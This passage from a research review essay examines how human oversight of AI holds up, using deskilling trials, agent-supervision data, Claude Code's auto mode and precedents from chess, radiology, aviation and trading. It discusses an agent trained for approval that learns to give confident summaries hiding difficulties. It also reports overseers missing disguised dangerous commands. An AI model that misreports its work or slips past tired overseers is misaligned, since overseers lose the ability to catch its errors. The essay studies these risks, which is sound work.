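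Liu and colleagues cite similar evidence from schools. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, secondary-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor, which supported the pupils' own work, reduced the harm but did not remove it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library they had never used, and gave half of them a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, a skill programmers need to find mistakes in an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and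 had to fix them.

Here too, how people used AI seemed to make a difference. Programmers who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations of the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more. Each style of use had only two to seven people, so these figures are only weak evidence.

All these trials concern people who are practising or learning. They show that AI can take away practice, but not that experienced doctors would lose skills they already have. A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is closer to that question, but it was observational, so if doctors find fewer growths after a clinic adopts AI, the cause could be the AI, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. The study is a reason to run a trial with experienced doctors, but it is weaker evidence than the trials with learners.

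### Bainbridge's irony and the tired overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less she knows about what is happening. She is therefore least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over. For example, a doctor might watch a system handle 5,000 ordinary cases of chest pain. When it fails on a rare one, she must treat a patient she hasn't examined, with skills she has hardly used for years.

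Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its overseer approves one request after another and gradually stops reading closely. She also gets worse at recognising mistakes because she no longer does the work herself.

Training could then make the problem worse. If developers train the agent to win approval, a tired overseer rewards whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out the difficulties. The next version of the agent would produce more summaries like that, and its overseers would catch even less.

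Their argument is plausible, but their position paper includes no trial. Much of the evidence it cites concerns people who use AI to write or solve problems. It also cites research on experienced programmers who oversee coding agents, which found that some programmers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. That shows careless checking, but it doesn't show that the programmers' ability had declined. To test the central claim, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and measure how many planted errors they caught when rested, both at the start and at the end.

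Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge a page, while people using an agent decide whether to authorise one step of a plan that is already under way. That difference is real, but the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind became more accurate with practice, so checking AI doesn't always make people worse at it. However, those fact-checkers were doing the research themselves, not just approving someone else's.

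### Keeping people in practice

If people stop thinking and practising when they work with AI, employers and developers can reorganise the work. Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to do this. A screen could prompt a doctor for her own diagnosis before showing the system's. The system could group related orders for her to review together, and require her approval only where her judgement is useful. Her employer could rotate staff, require some cases without AI, and plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them.

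Experiments support some of these ideas. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less when they were asked to decide before seeing its advice. Their own trial supports showing evidence without a verdict, at least for less practised people. The school trial supports tutors that help pupils work through a problem, though even the tutor that did this caused some harm.

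Dividing the work is another promising approach. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, the AI could measure a tumour on a scan while the doctor decided whether the tumour explained the patient's symptoms. But the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways that explain the better results. The 2024 review found only three experiments that fixed the division in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

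The work rules have much less evidence behind them. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research from other fields for rotation, breaks and planted errors, but report no trial of whether these measures keep people good at overseeing agents. Practice without AI may also be hard to enforce. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check that people complied.

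An employer could monitor its staff in a similar way, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. They also report early signs that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. A vendor whose system makes doctors think harder could therefore lose customers to a vendor whose system gives the answer.

### From an hour to a career

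The fractions trials took about 15 minutes and the programming study took about an hour, so they can't show whether a small loss grows over years or disappears after a week of practice. Liu and colleagues cite another trial, by Barcaui (2025), that found lasting harm among university students who had used AI for coursework, but even a course is short compared with the decades a doctor works.

The stakes were also low. Liu and colleagues paid people the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and told them mistakes carried no penalty. A doctor who could lose her licence might check more carefully, although she might have less time to check if she had two hundred orders to sign. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited from online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from such platforms may not apply to professionals.

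The models are often out of date as well. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study used GPT-4o, a chat assistant that answered their questions one at a time. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, because they need to ask fewer questions and have less to think about.

Average accuracy can also hide what a person contributes. If a doctor wrongly overruled the system in ten minor cases but correctly stopped one fatal prescription, she would lower the hospital's accuracy, but most patients would want her to stay. Experiments that count every mistake equally can't detect the value of her contribution, and a laboratory would need very many cases to study disasters that happen once in 10,000.

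Researchers also need tasks whose answers they can score. The 2024 review left out any task that either a person or an AI could not do alone, although some of the best uses of AI may be among them. Experiments on accuracy are also of little use for decisions that depend on values, such as whether a dying patient should have a painful treatment that might give him another month. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is a strong reason for the hospital to ask the patient, but it doesn't show that a doctor has to do the asking.

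## Usage records and surveys: what people delegate and what they want to keep

Experiments measure what people and AI can achieve together, but we need records of ordinary use to learn what people do outside them. The companies that sell AI hold most of those records. The most detailed public source is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how customers use Anthropic's model, Claude.

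### Sorting conversations

The first paper in the series, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), sorted conversations into five patterns, which later reports kept. The examples here are from a hospital.

| Pattern | Example request | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Write this referral letter" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | "The spreadsheet still gives an error" | Automation |
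| Task iteration | "Good, but make the leaflet simpler" | Augmentation |
| Learning | "How does this drug affect the kidneys?" | Augmentation |
| Validation | "Have I missed anything in this plan?" | Augmentation |

Claude sorts the conversations, and researchers check a sample of its labels. Claude can see the conversation but not what the user does next, so if a doctor asks for a referral letter and then rewrites half of it, the index counts that as automation. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that the true share of augmentation may be higher. The opposite error is also possible. If a doctor asks Claude to explain a treatment and then prescribes it without thinking, the index counts the conversation as "learning", although she has handed over the decision.

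### A nearly even split in chat

In chat, the two groups have stayed close to half each.

| Claude.ai sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time, but they had also switched to a newer version of Claude to classify conversations. When they reclassified the August conversations with the older version, automation came to 45% instead of 49%, which was probably too low to put it ahead. The directive pattern had still risen significantly, so people were delegating more.

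By November, augmentation was again more common than automation. Anthropic (2026) suggested in its January report that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to work with Claude step by step. The company still saw an underlying trend towards automation, because the automated share was higher than at the start, but three week-long samples are weak evidence of a trend. In February 2026, augmentation's share was 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

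The mix of users changes as well. Between November and February, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The overall split includes personal requests, such as asking Claude for a football score, so it can shift even if no worker changes how she works.

### Business use

Companies mostly use Claude through its API, which lets their software send requests, often with no person there to reply to Claude. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of this use in August 2025 as automation, and most of it was still automation in November.

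The February figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that API automation had "decreased sharply", but that augmentation had risen only slightly. If both are right, more of the traffic must have fitted neither category. A likely reason is the growth of Claude Code, which breaks a job into many small requests that the index counts separately. A request to read one file doesn't look much like delegation or collaboration. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that companies have brought people back into the work. Over the same three months, the shares of API traffic for sales outreach and for automated trading at least doubled.

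Work is also moving from chat to the API. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% in the API. Anyone who looked only at chat could therefore miss a shift to automation. Suppose a firm does 100 tasks in chat and automates 50 of them. It then moves 20 tasks, half of them already automated, into a fully automated system. The split in chat is still even, with 40 tasks automated and 40 not, but the firm now automates 60 of its 100 tasks.

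In the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) looks more closely at how much Claude decides for itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy than sessions in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work within the same kind of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The autonomy gap was still 0.26 points when the products ran on the same class of model. How involved people stay therefore depends partly on the product they use.

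The same report has a finding more favorable to augmentation, which is that users did not put in less effort when Claude produced more. In work linked to the best-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in work linked to the worst-paid, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

All these figures describe one company's customers, and about a third of the chat conversations concern computing or mathematics. The first paper also left out business accounts. Anthropic publishes detailed summary data, which lets other researchers check its analysis, but they can't reclassify the conversations because those are private.

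### From approving each step to stepping in

The link between experience and delegation differs between chat and agents. In chat, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand over a complete task, PPC Land reports. They were more likely to revise work together with Claude, and their conversations succeeded more often, as judged by Claude. Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more. These users may have learned that collaboration works better, or people who prefer to delegate may have stopped using Claude.

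Experienced users give AI agents more autonomy. Claude Code originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they tended to step in when something looked unusual.

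This may be a sensible way to supervise. A doctor who watches a system work and stops it twice could be paying more attention than one who signs every order. The pattern could also mean that experienced users set harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and the growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, gives Anthropic's explanation that people were gradually coming to trust the agent but still allowed it less freedom than it could handle. If so, some of the restraint on agents in early 2026 came from habit and could change.

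In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, an AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user no longer has to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that users approved 97% of requests, which is equivalent to a doctor reviewing two hundred orders and refusing six.

Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. More worryingly, when Anthropic disguised a dangerous command, people caught it 13.6% of the time and auto mode caught it 89% of the time. It reports that in real use, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users chose their own mode, so this difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were doing. Anthropic also benefits if customers leave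 its agents running, and it says teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

Even so, the results of the test with disguised commands are a serious problem for anyone who relies on a human in the loop. If they hold up elsewhere, requiring a person to approve every step of a coding agent's work would be less safe than having software check it. People would have to contribute earlier, by deciding what the agent may access or change, or later, by judging the finished work.

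### How much of its own research Claude leads

Anthropic also measures automation among its own staff. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, AI collaborates with people, and at level 4 it leads a task from start to finish under supervision. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Levels 3 and 4 together made up more than 90%.

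By this measure, collaboration was still the most common way of working, which fits what the staff told METR, but automation grew very quickly. Anthropic rated the tasks with its own models, which could label a task as led by Claude even though a researcher had carefully prepared it. Such errors would affect the level of the index more than its growth, unless researchers also changed how they recorded their work.

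*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail what supervision involves. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many were building tools to monitor the agents instead. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

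That wait makes people important to the process, but it also gives the company a reason to remove them. It is a real workplace example of the bottleneck in Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law. Whether Anthropic should shorten the wait depends on how much people improve the work when they look at it, which the number of hours doesn't measure.

### When the user hands over a judgement

People can also delegate judgements that have little to do with work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for cases where the assistant could weaken a user's grip on reality, moral judgement or control over their own actions. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's suspicion that his neighbours are plotting against him, call his partner abusive after hearing only his side, or write a breakup message that he sends unchanged.

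Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to distort the user's view of reality, one in 2,100 their value judgements, and one in 6,000 their actions. A service with ten million conversations a day would have nearly 8,000 with the potential to distort the user's view of reality. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they rose over the period studied.

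Users rated these conversations higher than others. Training an assistant on ratings could therefore reward it for taking over people's judgement, just as such training rewards flattery. The data rarely showed what happened after a conversation, so the study measures the potential for harm more than harm itself. The result is somewhat more credible because Anthropic employees worked on the study and it reflects poorly on their own product.

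Many of these users were asking for advice or revising a draft, which would count as augmentation in the index. An even split between augmentation and automation is therefore weak evidence of whether people are still thinking for themselves.

### Jobs for beginners

If AI mostly augmented workers, we might expect employers to want at least as many of them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested this with US payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, but not among older workers in the same occupations. In their August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement, but employment of these young workers was 19% below that of their peers.

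The 2025 paper also used the Economic Index to separate occupations where people mainly automate tasks with Claude from those where they mainly augment their work. The decline for young workers was concentrated in the automating occupations. This supports the idea that the type of use matters, but the finding depends on the same rough labels and on chats that may have come from students or hobbyists rather than people in those jobs.

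The gap could also have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in US tax law made software research more expensive. The gap also began to open in late 2022, when chat assistants were new and few companies had reorganised around them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these objections by showing that the gap remains when they compare workers inside the same firm and when they leave out technology companies. A shock that hits a whole firm can't easily explain why its young programmers fared worse than its other young staff. But a firm that had hired too many programmers might cut back on beginners first, with or without AI.

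Employers' accounts fit the pattern. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic cut the junior share of its technical hires from 27% to 9%, Business Today reports, and its managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical knowledge. Anthropic and its customers probably adopted AI earlier than most employers.

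This is a problem for the middle path even if nobody loses a job. Experienced people keep their jobs because they have judgement, which most of them developed by doing the junior work that companies now give to AI. Companies that hire fewer beginners may therefore run short of good supervisors later.

### What workers want

Usage records can't tell us whether people are happy with the arrangement. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. For each task, workers chose how much human involvement they wanted on a five-point scale:

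- H1: AI does the task alone.
- H2: AI needs a little human input at key points.
- H3: the person and AI are equal partners.
- H4: AI needs substantial human input to do the task well.
- H5: AI can't do the task without continuous human involvement.

Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers also welcomed automation for about 46% of tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. The two results are compatible, since a nurse may want AI to fill in forms on its own but want to work with it when deciding how to treat a wound.

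Fifty-two AI experts rated how much human involvement the same tasks required. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary. An employer who cared only about cost would have no reason to keep people involved in those tasks just because they wanted to be. The ratings date from early 2025, and better agents have probably widened the gap since, because they reduce the human involvement a task requires without changing what workers enjoy.

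The work people wanted to hand over also differed from the work they were using AI for. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only about 1% of Claude.ai use in the first Economic Index data. Programmers and writers adopted AI early because it was good at their work, not because they were the most eager to automate it.

Anthropic's June report comes closest to comparing what people want with what they do, because it links survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. When asked what they hoped an AI economy would look like in ten years, over half described meaningful work in collaboration with AI, and just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so some must have wanted both. About a third hoped everyone would share the gains.

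The people who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and sense of meaning, and were as likely as anyone else to say they were learning more with AI. Anthropic concedes that people can lose skills while believing they are learning, and the fractions and programming trials are good reason to test this directly. The sample is also unusual. Only 12% of respondents were women, about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, and the survey excluded people who rarely used Claude. People whose employers had replaced them with Claude would be unlikely to take part.

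Respondents worried more about other people's jobs than their own. One in ten thought they would likely lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

### What the public wants, and who decides

People outside the industry are more cautious. In a June 2025 survey of about 5,000 US adults by the independent Pew Research Center, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives, but 73% would let it help them at least a little with everyday activities. These views are close to the middle path, although Pew did not ask what people would give up for it.

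Campaign groups have found similar unease when asking about a more dramatic choice. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which later helped coordinate the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published a survey of 2,000 US adults. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. Few people will object to waiting for proof of safety when the question doesn't mention a delayed cure or a rival country. The result is good evidence that the public has little enthusiasm for a race, but weaker evidence that voters would accept the drawbacks of stopping one.

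People act less cautiously than their survey answers suggest. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 40% of US employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. A programmer may, without hypocrisy, want a society that keeps people in charge and still let an agent write her code, because refusing would slow her down and change nothing about the society.

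Workers also don't make most of the decisions about whether AI assists or replaces them. About half of conversations are still collaborative in chat, where a person chooses how to work, but automation has dominated in the API, where a company sets up the system. Part of the difference comes from the kind of work companies send through the API, but a worker who wanted an equal partnership with AI usually has no say in whether her employer builds a system to do the work without her.

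## Earlier cases: chess, radiology, the cockpit and trading

Chess players, radiologists, airline pilots and share traders all worked with very capable software long before chat assistants existed. Their experience offers some evidence of how long such partnerships can last and what ends or preserves them.

### Chess: a partnership of about ten years

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, and each could consult a chess program during play. It was the first event of its kind, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Organisers later ran "freestyle" tournaments, in which players could use computers without restriction. The main series had eight events between May 2005 and April 2008, according to a forum history by Ozymandias (2019).

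In June 2005 two amateurs with three computers beat teams of strong grandmasters, even though the grandmasters knew more chess, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports. In teams like these, the human partner usually decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024).

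*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by programs playing alone in the same period, to measure how much the human partner added. It used a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. If teams and programs had been equally good, each would have filled about half of the top places. Teams took 85 of the top 100 when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half when ranked by the average size of their mistakes. The evidence for a human advantage is therefore mixed. It is also indirect, because playing like a stronger program isn't the same as winning.

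Gwern dates the end of the teams' advantage to about 2007, when they increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. He gives no data for that date, and the main tournaments stopped the next year. A reasonable estimate is that teams had an edge from 1998, or 2005 at the latest, until 2007 or 2008. People still prepare opening moves for their programs, but by 2024 a program was also choosing which engine's moves to follow.

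### Radiology: more scans and more radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected computers to replace them within five years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. The article reports that the number of radiologists is instead growing steadily and may rise by 26% or more over the next three decades. In the United States, radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* adds that vacancy rates are at an all-time high.

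One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that reading took up 36% of their time, and much of the rest went on supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. A reader of the article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read. Another reason is that most products look for only one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data.

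Regulators and insurers also favour keeping a doctor involved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a doctor to read the scan and sign the report unless the software's maker has proved, among other things, that the software will reject scans outside its competence. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, but a vendor can remove that obstacle by accepting the liability itself. The maker of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, compensates clinics for the software's errors if the clinics have followed the FDA's conditions.

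Demand has grown too. When a hospital in Vancouver replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity on CT scans nearly doubled within a year, but none lost their jobs. Faster results encouraged doctors to order more scans, and US imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

A partnership can also last for years without doing much good. From 2001, the US Medicare programme paid radiologists extra for using early detection software on mammograms, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet a large study found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare kept paying extra until 2018.

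Today's software is much better. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half of the women, AI scored the mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those scored 10 were read by two radiologists, while the rest were read by one (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

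*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, including the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which screening may have missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was no worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cautions that the trial covers one country and one AI system.

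MASAI is a good example of augmentation because a person still read every mammogram and screening found more cancers. But it also reduced reading per woman by 44%, so a hospital would need about 1.8 times as many mammograms to keep the same radiologists busy. Screening programmes can't easily grow that much because they invite a fixed group of women, although new guidelines extend screening to more age groups. Radiologists' jobs are therefore safer where demand can grow or hospitals are short of staff. The head of New York City's public hospitals already thinks AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an AuntMinnie opinion article that disagrees with him.

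### The cockpit: a second pilot to check the first

Autopilots can fly an airliner for hours, but European rules still require two pilots on commercial jets. Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, for up to two and a half hours at a time. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study commissioned by EASA, concluded that nobody can currently show this would be as safe as having two pilots at work.

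The autopilot handles the controls, but it can't fully check the pilot's decisions. In one simulator test, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. A colleague can also notice signs of incapacitation, such as sweating, closing eyes or illogical actions. Pilots in an earlier simulation took about 90 seconds on average to recognise that a colleague was incapacitated, and today's sensors are less reliable than a colleague.

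Waking the other pilot isn't a quick solution, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after sleep. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask. The pilot flying also can't leave the seat, although healthy pilots need a toilet break about every two hours.

Manufacturers did not share full details of their planned systems, so the study can't rule out a better cockpit. EASA intends to develop new monitoring and workload-reducing technology and try it with two pilots first. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology demonstrably improves safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

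Gwern doubts that pilots make flying safer, because human error now causes most airline accidents. But accident records leave out the crashes that pilots prevented, and preventing crashes is a large part of the second pilot's job. A fair test would compare similar flights with and without a second pilot.

In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped letting single pilots fly certain older Cessna Citation jets that normally require two. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* reports that those jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as similar models approved for one pilot. Both groups had only one pilot, so the figures are better evidence about the aircraft and training than about the value of a second pilot. The FAA also counted aircraft rather than hours flown, so heavier use could explain some of the gap. Still, the result supports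 EASA's view that manufacturers must redesign a cockpit before removing a pilot from it.

### Trading: limits instead of approval

Trading is the clearest case of Gwern's bottleneck argument. People stopped making individual trading decisions because they were too slow. A price advantage may last for microseconds, so a firm that waited for a person's approval would lose it to a faster rival.

The danger became obvious on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the total. Old code, unused since 2003, was still on Knight's servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted filled orders,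 without checking whether the old code still worked. When Knight installed new software in 2012, a technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

That morning, a setting meant for the new software activated the old code on the eighth server. The code no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. Knight made four million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. It lost more than $460 million.

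People were watching but couldn't control what was happening. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up, but their screen didn't show the firm's limits or sound an alarm. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

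A person could not realistically have approved every order. At ten seconds each, reviewing the four million trades would have taken one person more than a year without a break. Since 2011, US rules have instead required brokers to use automatic controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. People still choose the limits and are responsible for them. Firms must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

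Knight had broken these rules. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Its chief executive had signed a certificate without noticing that its wording was wrong. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* (2013).

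### What kept people involved

| | Chess | Radiology | Cockpit | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed of a human check | Uses playing time and adds slips | Expert time, but most patients can wait | Another pilot's pay; checks happen during the flight | Far too slow for each trade |
| Visibility of errors | Stronger programs expose them | A missed cancer may stay hidden for months or years | A colleague can catch many at once | Losses appear quickly, but often too late |
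| Liability | None beyond losing the game | Doctors and hospitals, or sometimes the vendor | Mainly the airline | The broker |
| Law or contract | Tournament rules allowed free use of computers | Usually a doctor's reading, for approval and insurance | Two pilots on commercial jets | Automatic limits, yearly review and certification |
| Growth in demand | Little; the main series ended in 2008 | Strong growth in imaging | Long-term growth in air travel | Automated trading became more important |
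| Result | Human advantage disappeared | People remain, with less reading per mammogram | Two pilots remain | People set limits but don't approve each trade |

People have stayed in radiology and the cockpit, where mistakes can kill and there is usually time for a second opinion. Rules and insurance also help keep them there. Because these conditions occur together, four cases can't show which matters most. But neither growing demand nor the risk of an enormous loss was enough to keep people making individual trading decisions, where speed seems to have mattered more.

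Content moderation fits the same pattern. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, where there are far too many posts for people to check and a typical mistake does much less harm than a missed tumour.

The legal protection may also be temporary. The FDA already allows some software to work without a doctor, and EASA would consider smaller crews if new technology proved safe enough. Both regulators keep people involved because machines haven't yet met a safety standard, so better machines could weaken the case for requiring people.

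### Why general AI could be different

All four technologies were narrow, which left people with other work to do. A radiologist whose software flags tumours can spend more time advising other doctors, and a trader can set the limits for trading software. A general AI might do those tasks too. Chess may be the most worrying precedent because the software came to do nearly the whole task, leaving little for the human partner.

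None of these machines had goals beyond its task. Knight's software kept trading because of a faulty count, and it didn't try to hide its orders or prevent staff from stopping it. A second pilot or an automatic limit can catch many ordinary errors, but these cases don't show how well either would work against a system trying to avoid detection.

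## Laws, contracts and limits that could hold the middle in place

Rules and insurance helped keep radiologists and second pilots employed, and supporters of a middle path want similar restraints for general AI. Some would limit the AI systems themselves, while others would reserve certain decisions or jobs for people. All of these restraints have to work even when someone could make money by breaking them.

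### A ceiling on computing power

Aguirre would start with hard limits on computing, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. No AI output could depend on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, including training, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. When he wrote in March 2025, no company had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP to train a system.

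The limits would bind the companies that make AI chips and run large data centres. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips, so regulators would have few companies to watch. Much of the enforcement could be built into the chips. A chip could be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop after a licensed amount of work until a regulator renewed its permission. A regulator could also check roughly where a chip was by timing its reply to a message. If a signed reply came back within a thousandth of a second, the chip couldn't be more than 150 km away, because light can only make a 300 km round trip in that time.

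Aguirre proposes that the United States first pause larger training runs, then negotiate with China and other chip-making countries to create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips.

By Aguirre's figures, the speed limit allows roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to work as one system. That is as much computing power as 100 to 10,000 human brains, based on the estimates that Restrepo cites. A hospital could replace every doctor with AI and stay far below the limit. The limit is meant to prevent runaway superintelligence, and Aguirre concedes that it probably wouldn't stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society.

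Governments have so far used computing thresholds only to decide which developers have extra duties. A 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump rescinded it in 2025, and the European Union has special rules for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither set a limit on training compute, so there is no record of how well a limit would work.

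### Whether efficiency and scaffolds defeat the ceiling

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Suppose a dangerous system would need D FLOP with today's methods, the limit is C, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year. The limit then keeps that system out of reach for

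t = log(D/C) / log(g) years

With a yearly improvement of 2.5 times, a system that needs 100 times the limit would come within it in about five years, and one that needs ten times the limit would do so in about two and a half.

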